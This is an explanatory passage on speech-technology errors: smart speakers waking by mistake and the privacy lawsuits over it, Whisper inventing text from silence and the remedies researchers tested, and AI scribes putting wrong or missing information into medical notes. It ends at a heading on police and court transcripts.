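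Some triggers resemble the wake word. "Head coach" and "pickle" woke devices set to "Echo", "hey, Charity" woke the HomePod, and "I care about" woke devices set to "Alexa". Many other triggers did not obviously resemble the wake word, and the researchers often could not reproduce a misactivation by reading the subtitles aloud. Voice, accent, background music and room acoustics all seem to affect misactivations. *Narcos*, a show with a lot of Spanish dialogue, caused the most misactivations per word.

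For the Amazon and Google devices, between 96.4% and 99.3% of the misactivations appeared both on camera and in the company's online log, so a light almost always meant the company had a recording. Most misactivations were short, but the longest tenth lasted at least ten seconds on the HomePod and nine on the Google Home Mini, long enough to capture a few sentences.

A second study from the same year, *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), covered 11 speakers from eight manufacturers and found hundreds of accidental triggers in television shows, news and other recordings. The researchers also constructed triggers by using a pronouncing dictionary to find phrases that differ from the wake word by only a few sounds. Earlier work had shown that "cocaine noodles" could pass for "OK Google".

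Neither study measured what happens in homes. Television dialogue is nearly continuous and often has music behind it, whereas a household is silent for much of the day. The hourly rates also exclude activations caused by the real wake word in a broadcast, because Dubois and colleagues treated those as legitimate. WHYY describes one such activation, in which a Burger King advertisement that began "OK Google" made Google Home speakers describe the Whopper even though nobody in the room wanted an answer.

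### An estimate for ten million speakers

An event as unlikely as the one in Portland can still happen regularly if enough devices are in use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten million speakers each hear two hours of talk a day, and that one misactivation in 100 million goes through the whole chain and sends a message. At the peak rate of 0.95 misactivations an hour, each speaker would misactivate about 700 times a year (0.95 × 2 × 365 = 694). Together, the speakers would misactivate about 7 billion times a year and send about 70 conversations to contacts.

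The result depends heavily on how often a device wakes by mistake, as the next table shows. Evidence in the Washington lawsuit suggested an average of one to three false wakes per Alexa device per month.

| Misactivation rate | Per device per year | Messages per year from ten million devices |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in the television test (0.95 an hour) | 694 | 69 |
| Average of the worst devices in that test (0.40 an hour) | 292 | 29 |
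| Evidence in the Alexa lawsuit (1 to 3 a month) | 12 to 36 | 1 to 4 |

The last row is probably closest to ordinary Echo use, because it comes from devices in people's homes. But it is an average, and the court pointed out that the rate varies greatly between households. A family with a member named Alexa, or one that drives a Lexus, could expect false wakes every day. The television test played dialogue next to the speakers for hours and included wake words that misactivate more than "Alexa" does. Its devices also ran software from 2019 and 2020.

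Nobody knows how likely a misactivation is to end in a sent message, so the right-hand column is not a forecast. WHYY reports one similar case from the year before the Portland incident, in which a man in North Carolina said his Echo had sent 20 seconds of his conversation to his insurance agent.

According to the plaintiffs' account in the court order, Amazon called false wakes "exceedingly rare" inside the company. It declined to call them "very rare" in public because, even at one error in a million decisions, most owners would eventually experience one.

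### Lawsuits over Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa

Users have sued all three companies over recordings that their assistants made by mistake. Most of these claims concern the recording and what the company did with it, rather than messages sent to contacts.

Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a 2019 lawsuit over Siri recordings. Bloomberg Law's *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025) dates the final approval to 4 September 2025. An amended order signed on 22 September, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), covers American owners of Siri devices whose private communications Apple obtained or shared through "an unintended Siri activation" between 17 September 2014 and 31 December 2024. The plaintiffs alleged that Apple let contractors listen to such recordings and shared data with advertisers. Apple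 did not admit wrongdoing, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025). Owners could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices, but CBS News' *Got a bank deposit from "Lopez Voice Assistant"?* reports actual payments of about $8 per device and at most $40.10 per person.

According to the National Law Review's *HEY GOOGLE, THAT'LL BE 68 MILLION!*, a federal court in California approved Google's $68 million settlement on 13 October 2026, seven years after the litigation began. One group of claimants bought Google-made devices. The other consists of users and members of their households whose communications Google recorded through a "False Accept", its term for a misactivation, or disclosed to an outside review firm. The parties estimated that each purchaser would receive $18 to $56 and each member of the second group $2 to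 $10. People had submitted about 1.49 million claims by the end of September. Thubron's *Google agrees to $68 million settlement in voice assistant eavesdropping lawsuit* reports that Google also denied wrongdoing.

Neither sum says much about how often Siri or Google Assistant misactivated, since both companies settled before a trial could test the evidence.

Amazon has contested its case, and on 31 March 2026 it won most of the ruling. The judge rejected the consumer protection claims, finding that Amazon had told customers that false wakes happen and why, and that the plaintiffs had not shown that they ever read the disclosures they called misleading. But claims by people who lived with an Alexa device that someone else had registered survived in part. MLex's *Amazon fails to fully avoid US wiretapping case over Alexa recordings* (2026) reports that the judge declined to rule for Amazon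 on their false-wake recordings, and that one open question was whether such interceptions are intentional. This question is difficult for any system with a threshold, because Amazon does not intend any particular false wake but sells the device knowing that some will occur. *Amazon Fights Revival Of Class Claim In Alexa Recording Suit* (Adlin, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the plaintiffs were trying to revive their consumer protection claim.

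### Assistants built on language models

Companies are now replacing the assistants in these lawsuits. Thubron reports that Google is making Gemini, its assistant built on a large language model, the default on Android devices in place of Google Assistant. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often Gemini or its competitors activate by mistake. If a device still waits for a wake word, a better language model changes what happens after the detector activates the assistant, but not how often the detector is wrong.

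Older assistants could carry out only a fixed set of commands, and background talk usually did not match any of them. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) studied utterances that a mobile voice assistant could not handle. Unintended activations made up 70.56% of the distinct utterances labelled, and many were long fragments of background speech. The study removed duplicates, so this figure does not measure how often unintended activations occur. The finding suggests that an assistant's failure to understand often protects its user, because an unintended activation that matches no command leads to no action, although a recording may remain. A language model can find a plausible request in almost any text, so an assistant built on one could lose some of this protection.

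The same ability could help an assistant recognise that nobody is talking to it. A sentence about floorboards followed by another person's reply does not look like a command. Software that reads the transcript can use that evidence, but a wake-word detector cannot. Dubois and colleagues noted in 2020 that companies were already running a second check of this kind on their own servers, and proposed moving it onto the device so that fewer recordings would leave the home.

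*Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) tested a filter that works on transcribed text. Part of the test used only cases that the existing system had got wrong, either by ignoring a genuine request or by accepting an unintended one. With its threshold at 0.90, the filter accepted 70.32% of the genuine requests and stopped 39.88% of the unintended activations. These were the hardest cases, so error rates in everyday use should be much lower.

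## Whisper and the sentences nobody said

A speech recogniser can hallucinate, producing fluent text that matches nothing said in the recording, even when nobody is talking. The best-documented cases come from Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022 and which anyone can download and build into a product. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) counts about 4.6 million downloads a month for one version, large-v3, eight times as many as for its nearest open competitor.

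A reader can often work out a misheard word from its sound, but not an invented sentence, because no words in the recording correspond to it. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "the sky" transcribed as "this guy". A reader who says "this guy" aloud can work out what the speaker meant.

### How Whisper turns sound into text

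OpenAI trained Whisper to predict the transcripts of 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, as Radford, Kim and colleagues explain in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2023). Whisper is an end-to-end recogniser made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes 30 seconds of sound at a time, padding shorter recordings, and converts it into numbers that describe the sound. The decoder produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the encoder's numbers and the text so far. In the simplest setting, it adds the most probable token and repeats until that token is an end-of-text marker.

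The decoder is therefore a language model with sound as an extra input. Clear speech makes one word far more probable than the rest, but silence favours no particular word, so the choice depends on the word probabilities the decoder learned in training. The correct transcript of silence is empty, and Whisper produces it only if the end marker is the most probable token at the first step. If the decoder outputs a word instead, the next word is easier to predict. For example, after "thanks for", "watching" is likely whatever the recording contains.

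The training data made this worse. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, point out that nobody checked the transcripts by hand, so silence, noise or music could be paired with arbitrary text. A video might end with music while its subtitles read "thanks for watching". A model trained on enough such pairs learns to produce those words from music alone. Barański and colleagues found that Whisper's most common hallucinated phrases include "thanks for watching" and a credit to Amara, a subtitling community.

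Whisper has a built-in check for silence, but it often fails. The decoder estimates the probability that a passage contains no speech. By default, Whisper discards the passage if this probability is above 0.6 and the average logarithm of the token probabilities is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. If Whisper transcribes silence as "thanks for watching", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95 for the three words, the average logarithm is about −0.28. This is above −1, so Whisper keeps the sentence even if it puts the probability of no speech at 0.9. Aparin and colleagues found that invented text often has both high word probabilities and a low no-speech probability, so it meets neither condition for being discarded.

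An older type of recogniser is less prone to this. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 and the recogniser Conformer-CTC on 8,732 clips of street sounds. Whisper produced output for 99.97% of them and Conformer-CTC for 13.52%. A CTC recogniser labels each short slice of sound with a piece of text or a "blank", so it can label silence as blank. The two systems also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

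### Koenecke and colleagues' test on 13,140 recordings

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues report the first large-scale outside test of Whisper's transcripts. Allison Koenecke had also led the 2020 study of racial disparities in speech recognition. The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each.

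The researchers ran every segment through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to change between runs, while correctly transcribed words stayed the same. In one segment, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript went on to describe softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the second described dipping sticks in egg wash. They selected segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the speaker had said, then checked them by hand.

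They confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Some of these failed in only one run, so 312 of about 26,280 transcripts were affected, or 1.2%. Both figures are probably too low because the method missed any invention that was identical in both runs.

Of the 312 transcripts, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful. Violence, sexual content or stereotypes appeared in 19%, invented names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and false signs of authority, such as web addresses or a YouTuber's sign-off, in 8%. Some transcripts fell into more than one group. In one, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. Such inventions are most dangerous when the transcript becomes part of an official or medical record.

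Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The gap remained, at 1.8% and 1.1%, when the researchers matched the groups on age, education and other characteristics. They think the gap exists because people with aphasia pause more. On average, 41% of the duration of these speakers' segments contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% in the control group.

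The data support this explanation only in part. Segments with inventions had barely more silence than the others in the same group, with 42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia and 16.2% against 15.4% for the control group. In the researchers' statistical model, which separates the effects of several factors, going from 15% to 41% silence raises the odds of an invention by about 28%, while ten extra words raise them by about 75%.

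When the researchers ran the 187 segments through Whisper again in December 2023, only 12 of the transcripts still contained invented text. They attribute the improvement to an update the month before. However, they still found one new case of invented text in a random sample of 250 segments.

### Why published rates range from 1% to 100%

Later studies used recordings without speech, so any words in the transcript are invented. Their rates for large-v3 are much higher and vary widely. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026), for example, used several public collections of environmental sounds.

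| Study | Recordings | What counts as invented text | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | 13,140 segments of speech | Invented phrases, checked by hand | 1.4% |
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 clips of sounds, noise and silence | Any letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | Any words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | The same 42 clips | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |
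| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 8,732 clips of street sounds | Text with a no-speech probability of 0.6 or less | 76.08% |
| Aparin and colleagues | The same 8,732 clips | Text that passes Whisper's two-part check | 95.98% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 8,732 clips | Any output | 99.97% |

The rates differ partly because the counting rules differ. The last three rows describe the same model and clips, from the UrbanSound8K collection, and the rate falls as the rule excludes more output. A high rate can also come mostly from trivial text. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Whisper transcribed 55.2% of the clips as the single word "so", and only 8.5% of the inventions were longer than five tokens.

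Clip length also affects how often Whisper invents text. Barański and colleagues took 200 clips without speech and cut or joined them to set lengths. Whisper produced text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the 30-second versions. The same sound often led to different text at different lengths. The type of sound made less difference. In a separate set of 8,272 ten-second clips, the rates ranged from 31.4% for background sounds to 48.9% for sounds with no clear source. These rates are all well above the 11.6% for ten-second clips in the smaller sample, which again suggests that the results depend heavily on which clips are tested.

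Zolkepli measured this effect by running large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of seven collections and counting two obvious failures: words where a separate program detected no voice, and long runs of the same token. The failure rate was 54.70% for AudioSet, which consists of YouTube clips with heavy background noise, compared with 2.94% for recorded meetings and 0.01% for carefully prepared readings. GigaSpeech also contains YouTube audio, but its makers had cut the clips to the parts where people speak, and its rate was 0.41%.

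Zolkepli's highest figure comes from 4,421 real clips without speech, where large-v3 produced words 99.9% of the time. Nearly all of these clips were in the test because large-v3 had already failed on them, so they can't show how often Whisper fails in general. They are still useful for comparing remedies.

Everyday recordings mix speech with silence and noise. In the closest experiment to this, Barański and colleagues took 80 short recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it or both. They detected loops or common invented phrases in 0.3% of the transcripts with one second of added sound, 11.9% with ten seconds and 44.5% with 30 seconds. Silence had a similar effect to noise. A service that sends Whisper only short passages of speech should therefore get far less invented text than one that leaves the microphone on between conversations.

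### Newer recognisers

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 problem segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They found no comparable inventions and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. However, the test favoured the competitors because it used only segments on which Whisper had failed, which excluded any that caused trouble only for another service, such as Google's.

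More recent systems do have the problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser for whispered speech (the title does not refer to OpenAI's Whisper). The researchers tested it and four other recognisers on 1,000 noisy clips with no speech, or with speech too faint to transcribe.

| System | Clips with invented text |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, after further training | 35.5% |
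| Fun-ASR | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 25.2% |
| Seed-ASR | 25.2% |
| The researchers' own system | 4.5% |

Four of the five systems invented text for at least a quarter of the clips. Xu and colleagues chose clips that were likely to cause false transcripts, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. They don't report a result for OpenAI's Whisper on these clips, and a comparison with its rates on other clips would be unreliable. Their own system learned to estimate the quality of the audio and rely less on it when it is poor. Its training also included many hours of pure noise, which probably helped too.

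### Why standard tests missed the fault

Developers usually test recognisers on collections such as LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobook recordings. Every clip contains speech, so the correct transcript is never empty. Large-v3 gets about 2% to 4% of the words wrong on the clearer part of LibriSpeech, depending on the study, but it produces text for most of the street sounds in UrbanSound8K.

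Adding silent clips to such a test would not be enough, because the usual score, word error rate, is undefined for them. If Whisper produces "thanks for watching" from silence, the rate is three inserted words divided by zero spoken words. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the share of such clips that produced any output instead.

When a recording contains speech, each invented word raises the word error rate by the same amount as a harmless error. Koenecke and colleagues compare an invented accusation with "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", which any reader can correct. The control speakers in the AphasiaBank test said about 16 words per segment, so 1,000 segments contain about 16,000 words. If the transcripts of 12 segments each gain 15 invented words, the error rate rises by 180/16,000, or 1.1 percentage points.

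Conversely, a test that measures only invented text can miss failures to transcribe speech. When Wang and colleagues retrained Whisper's entire decoder on noise with blank transcripts, the rate of invented text fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate on LibriSpeech rose to 100%. A recogniser that never produces text would score perfectly on silence, so a useful test has to include both silence and speech.

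### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to run a separate speech detector first and send Whisper only the parts that contain a voice. Barański and colleagues tried this on recordings with added noise. Without a detector, Whisper inserted so many words that the word error rate was 104.8%. A detector called Silero lowered the rate to 8.0%, while an older one, WebRTC, lowered it only to 68.3%. Results also depend on the type of sound. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 61% for Silero on a collection of environmental clips, which suggests that up to four in ten clips could still reach Whisper. A detector can also remove quiet speech by mistake.

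Another option is to delete common inventions afterwards. This is possible because Whisper often invents the same phrases. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of the inventions that Barański and colleagues collected. They listed such phrases, excluding expressions that people often use, and deleted the listed phrases and any repeated loops from the transcripts. This lowered the word error rate from 104.8% to 17.1%, and to 6.5% when combined with Silero. They also report that no detected inventions remained, but this was guaranteed because their detector looked for the same loops and listed phrases that the method deletes.

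Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested their own phrase list and found much less benefit. On UrbanSound8K, it reduced the rate only from 76.08% to 75.41%. A list can't safely include "so", Whisper's most common output for those clips, because people say it all the time. Rarer phrases are sometimes real too, so a filter that deletes "thanks for watching" would damage the transcript of a video in which the presenter says it.

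Other remedies change Whisper itself. A decoder layer in large-v3 has 20 attention heads, components that determine which earlier parts of the text influence the next token. Wang and colleagues switched off each in turn and found three that contributed heavily to invented text. Switching off all three reduced the rate on UrbanSound8K from 99.97% to 24.10%, but made Whisper worse at transcribing real speech. They then retrained only those three heads, leaving them on, with 105 hours of noise and music paired with blank transcripts. The rate fell to 15.51%, with almost no loss of accuracy on LibriSpeech. They used UrbanSound8K both to choose the heads and to test the result, so the benefit may be smaller on other sounds.

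Steering adjusts a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a recording, without changing the trained model itself. Aparin and colleagues used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the encoder's activations into thousands of simpler features. They identified the ten features that best predicted inventions and shifted them in the opposite direction. Across all their clips without speech, the rate of inventions fell from 86.88% to 27.33%. On a Chinese test, however, the share of wrong characters rose from 9.29% to 59.92%, partly because the autoencoder's training data included no Chinese speech.

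Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala adjusted the decoder instead. They compared its activations on noise clips that produced text with those on noise clips that didn't, found the main directions of difference, and removed those components during transcription. This raises the estimated no-speech probability, so Whisper's own check rejects more clips. When applied to every clip, the method also rejected 10.5% of the clearer LibriSpeech clips, all of which contain speech. A version that acts only when Whisper already gives some probability to silence rejected 2.86% of them.

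The next table compares the main remedies for large-v3. "Three collections" means the average across the three sets of clips that Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used. The last column gives the word error rate on the clearer part of LibriSpeech.

| Remedy | Clips without speech | Rate of invented text | Error rate on real speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech detector (WhisperX) | Three collections | 47.2% to 5.2% | 4.06% to 2.67% |
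| Phrase list | Three collections | 47.2% to 44.1% | no figure |
| Decoder adjustment, only when silence seems possible | Three collections | 47.2% to 4.1% | 4.06% to 6.17% |
| Three heads switched off | UrbanSound8K | 99.97% to 24.10% | 2.12% to 3.57% |
| Three heads retrained | UrbanSound8K | 99.97% to 15.51% | 2.12% to 2.19% |
| Steering with an autoencoder | UrbanSound8K | 95.98% to 19.88% | 2.11% to 3.70% |

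The speech detector performs best overall. It is only about one percentage point behind the decoder adjustment on inventions, and it made transcripts of real speech more accurate. But LibriSpeech is easy for a detector because the readers speak clearly, and these figures don't show how much speech it would cut from a mumbled conversation.

Another approach is to retrain the model on both silence and speech. Zolkepli examined a Malaysian version of Whisper whose developers had included noise in its training. It produced words for only 9.3% of clips of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for large-v3. But training on noise had made it produce less text in general. It recovered only 41.1% of the phrases in a test of real wording spoken by synthetic voices, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and it produced nothing for 58% of clips in which a voice repeated a word or phrase.

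To counter this, Zolkepli collected phrases that Whisper tends to invent and generated recordings of a synthetic voice saying them. The training data paired these recordings with transcripts of the phrases, and clips of noise with blank transcripts. In 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included these recordings, adding them reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32.

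The best version reduced the rate of invented text on room tone from 61.9% to 2.4% and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. Its word error rate on LibriSpeech rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. The recovery test used the same kind of synthetic speech as the training, so the improvement may be smaller for human voices.

A service can also leave the transcript unchanged and flag suspicious passages for the reader. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, compared ways to detect invented text, using real speech labelled by hand. Methods that examined the text did worse without a correct transcript to compare it with, and a service in daily use never has one. The best single method examined the decoder's internal activations and didn't need a correct transcript. Flagging doesn't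 remove any real speech, but somebody still has to listen to the recording.

### Models trained on Whisper's transcripts

Sentences that Whisper invents can also affect other models trained on its transcripts. Transcribing speech by hand is expensive, so developers often run Whisper on untranscribed recordings and train a new recogniser on the output. Zolkepli gives the examples of Distil-Whisper, the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper and Granary, a collection of speech in 25 European languages that NVIDIA used to train its Canary and Parakeet recognisers. The invented text can also enter the training data of language models. Koenecke and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos as training data for GPT-4.

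Suppose a developer has Whisper transcribe a million clips to train a new model, and 1% of the transcripts contain invented text. A filter that catches 95% of those 10,000 transcripts leaves 500, from which the new model learns to make the same mistake. Zolkepli is more concerned about the 9,500 that the filter removes. If one of those clips contains only music, the developer could have kept it and replaced the invented text with a blank transcript. With such clips deleted, the new model still learns how Whisper transcribes clear speech, but it doesn't learn how to handle silence because it sees almost no examples in which the correct transcript is blank.

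This argument is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test any of the recognisers it concerns, and some evidence counts against it. According to Wang and colleagues, Distil-Whisper's developers trained it on only the best transcripts and found it less prone than Whisper to inventing text on long recordings. NVIDIA added non-speech audio to Canary's training to reduce the problem. Testing these models on the same street sounds and room tone as Whisper would show how much of the fault they inherited.

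## Misheard speech in medical notes, police reports and court transcripts

An AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the clinical note. Usually, a speech recogniser transcribes the conversation and a large language model writes the note from the transcript. The doctor should check the note before it enters the patient's record. According to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*, 40% of British GPs have used a scribe. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports 27 products in England's health service. Other doctors later use these notes to prescribe and refer, so a mistake can affect a patient's care long after the conversation.

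### Wrong words, wrong summaries and omissions

Some errors begin with the speech recogniser. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch clinic where the stomach drug pantoprazole was transcribed as *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and the heart drug nebivolol as a remark that the patient reported no fun. Other substitutions are plausible in context. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report that the skin cream Cetraben became cetirizine, an oral antihistamine. Similar drug names, like homophones, are hard to tell apart by sound, and the rest of the sentence may fit either one.

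A second source of information, such as video, can make AI scribes more accurate. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on 100 simulated medication histories. It was 98% accurate with video and 81% with sound alone, presumably because a camera can capture the name printed on a packet. Even with video, it got eight medication names wrong.

The language model can also write a wrong summary of a correct transcript. In BJGP Life, a GP describes a note that recorded the GP telling a patient to continue their Prozac. Nobody had mentioned Prozac in the consultation, and it wasn't in the transcript. Other summaries distort what people did say. Fox and colleagues found summaries that recorded an ECG as already performed when the clinic still had to arrange it, and a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. In one telephone consultation,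 the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the scribe still produced a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

Omissions are the third source of error. One clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. Omissions are the hardest errors to define, because a summary has to leave things out. A note should omit a remark about the weather but not an allergy, which could be dangerous to leave out, and reviewers will disagree about many of the cases in between.

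### Healthwatch England's findings

Healthwatch England, the statutory watchdog for patients, began its research after people told local branches that AI scribes were putting errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), draws on a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults and 44 accounts volunteered by members of the public. In several accounts, the patient noticed an error that the professional had missed. One patient, who also works in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. The service eventually corrected it after the patient pointed it out, but called it a typo.

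The Next Web, citing the Guardian, describes cases behind the watchdog's warning. One patient was wrongly told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis and other conditions, because the scribe had dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination". Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. A third left out a consultant's instruction to give the patient a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

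Forty-four volunteered accounts can't show how common such errors are, partly because people with a complaint are more likely to write in. One person, though, reported that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians.

The poll suggests that patients can't be relied on to catch an AI scribe's errors. Of the 2,795 respondents who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of any scribe. Many of those appointments probably didn't involve one, but patients who don't know that software drafted their notes have less reason to check them.

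### Measured error rates

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations included British recordings with actors as patients, American clinic visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. An AI model searched every note and flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to examine. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, a third settled disagreements, and the researchers counted only the errors that survived.

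The panel kept 618 findings, or 1.09 per note, but many described the same mistake. Grouping the duplicates left an estimated total of about 265 distinct errors, roughly one for every two notes. Only 31.3% of notes contained an error, and the worst note had 18 findings. Of the 617 findings graded for severity, 476 (77%) could plausibly have changed treatment or affected safety. That share is high partly because the method had already discarded minor errors.

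The scribes did not have the access to patient records that many hospitals would provide, so they lacked names and dates and often made them up. One patient whose name was inaudible was recorded as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

The rate also depends on how strict the reviewing model is. Under a more lenient standard of proof, the same model confirmed 79.0% of a sample of proposed errors instead of 9.3%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in that sample were counted as having an error. A doctor who checked 21 of the counted errors agreed with 20, and a second doctor agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But the two doctors also judged all 13 rejected candidates mixed into those samples to be real errors. Either the strict count is too low or doctors tend to agree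 with whatever a checker shows them, and Fox and colleagues concede that they can't tell which from their test. The lead author works at Composo, which evaluates AI output and so has an interest in the subject, but the researchers have published their findings and prompts for others to check.

Three other studies used clinicians as judges or auditors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026), physicians rated drafts of their own notes during a two-month pilot. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* covers an orthopaedic office, and *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* tested a program that drafts discharge notes.

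| Study | Drafts examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 565 | 31.3% with at least one confirmed error |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 of 7,545 | 18% with an accidental omission |
| *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* | 68 | 8.8% with critical inaccuracies |
| *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* | 50 | six omissions and one invention |

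The omission figure agrees with that of Fox and colleagues, who found omissions in 15.4% of notes. In the orthopaedic office, five of the six bad notes occurred because the software treated background words or fragments of conversation as part of the consultation.

An audit in Ontario suggests that many products have this problem. The province's auditor general examined tests of 20 AI scribes that the government recommended to doctors. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), nine of the scribes invented information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed details about the patient's mental health. The tests used two simulated consultations, which is too few to show how often any one scribe fails.

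### Time saved, and the errors doctors make without AI

Doctors use scribes because paperwork takes up much of their day. Hassey and Gooch (2026) report in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* that an evaluation for NHS England of more than 17,000 patient encounters found that clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, while appointments became 8.2% shorter. Scribes saved two to three minutes per consultation. In a study of five American hospitals, the doctors who used scribes most saved more than half an hour a day after a year, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026).

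Checking takes up some of this time. *For the record*, a 2026 review of the technology, puts the average time to edit a draft at 4.5 minutes. At that rate, a doctor who sees 30 patients a day would spend two and a quarter hours editing, and would be strongly tempted to skim.

Notes written without AI contain errors too. Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* describes an earlier Healthwatch England survey in which a quarter of adults had found mistakes in their records. That figure covers a person's whole record, so it isn't comparable with a rate per note. The emergency department study offers a closer comparison. For each of the six omissions in the AI drafts, its researchers checked the notes six physicians had written by hand about the same case. In 21 of these 36 notes (58%), the physician had left out the same item. The researchers infer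 that most of the omitted items were not very important.

Few studies directly compare error rates in AI and human notes. Fox and colleagues cite one by Palm and colleagues (2025), in which 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits contained invented information. This is weak evidence because the scribe's vendor ran the study and used a single yes-or-no question, although any vendor bias would probably favour the scribe. Fox and colleagues also cite a comparison by Reddy and colleagues (2026), in which 30 raters who did not know who had written each note scored human notes above those from 11 AI scribes on every measure. However, *For the record* reports that AI notes often score well for organisation and thoroughness. The evidence suggests that scribes save time and probably make somewhat more errors than doctors, but nobody has measured the difference well.

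### Whether a scribe is a medical device

In Britain, whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set out this position on 29 July 2026 in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. A scribe is not a device if its only purpose is to transcribe a consultation, summarise it, draft a letter or suggest billing and diagnosis codes based on terms used in the consultation, all for a clinician to review. A scribe that suggests diagnoses or treatments is a device, even with an on-screen disclaimer to the contrary. So is one that saves its notes without review and orders tests by itself.

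Two of the agency's example products have the same function, summarising conversations, but only one is a device, because its manufacturer advertises that it guides diagnosis and improves patients' health. The agency expects manufacturers to design against hallucination, a known hazard, rather than simply warn about it. However, the device rules that would enforce this do not apply to a company whose scribe is not a device.

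The Royal College of Physicians objects that a summary is never purely administrative, because the software selects what is important enough to include. A doctor who reads "no allergies" will prescribe accordingly, whatever the manufacturer intended. The college also points out that suppliers previously had to register as makers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk category, to join the NHS list of approved products. It fears that individual clinicians and hospitals will now bear more of the responsibility for errors.

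Fortune (2025) describes a patient whose NHS record acquired false diagnoses from an AI summary tool in the low-risk category. Clinicians already had to review such tools' output before it entered the record, but the practice apparently failed to correct the mistakes. Registration alone would not have prevented these errors. A stricter category would have required an outside body to certify the product, and certification might have revealed the fault earlier.

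British policy is still changing. In September 2026 a national commission recommended regulating the specific medical functions within products such as AI scribes, according to techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*. The same day, HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, confirmed in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that it had begun investigating scribes in hospitals. The United States has no federal safeguard to vet scribe software, according to the safety researcher Raj Ratwani, quoted by HealthDay.

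### A police report in Utah and a court transcript in Indiana

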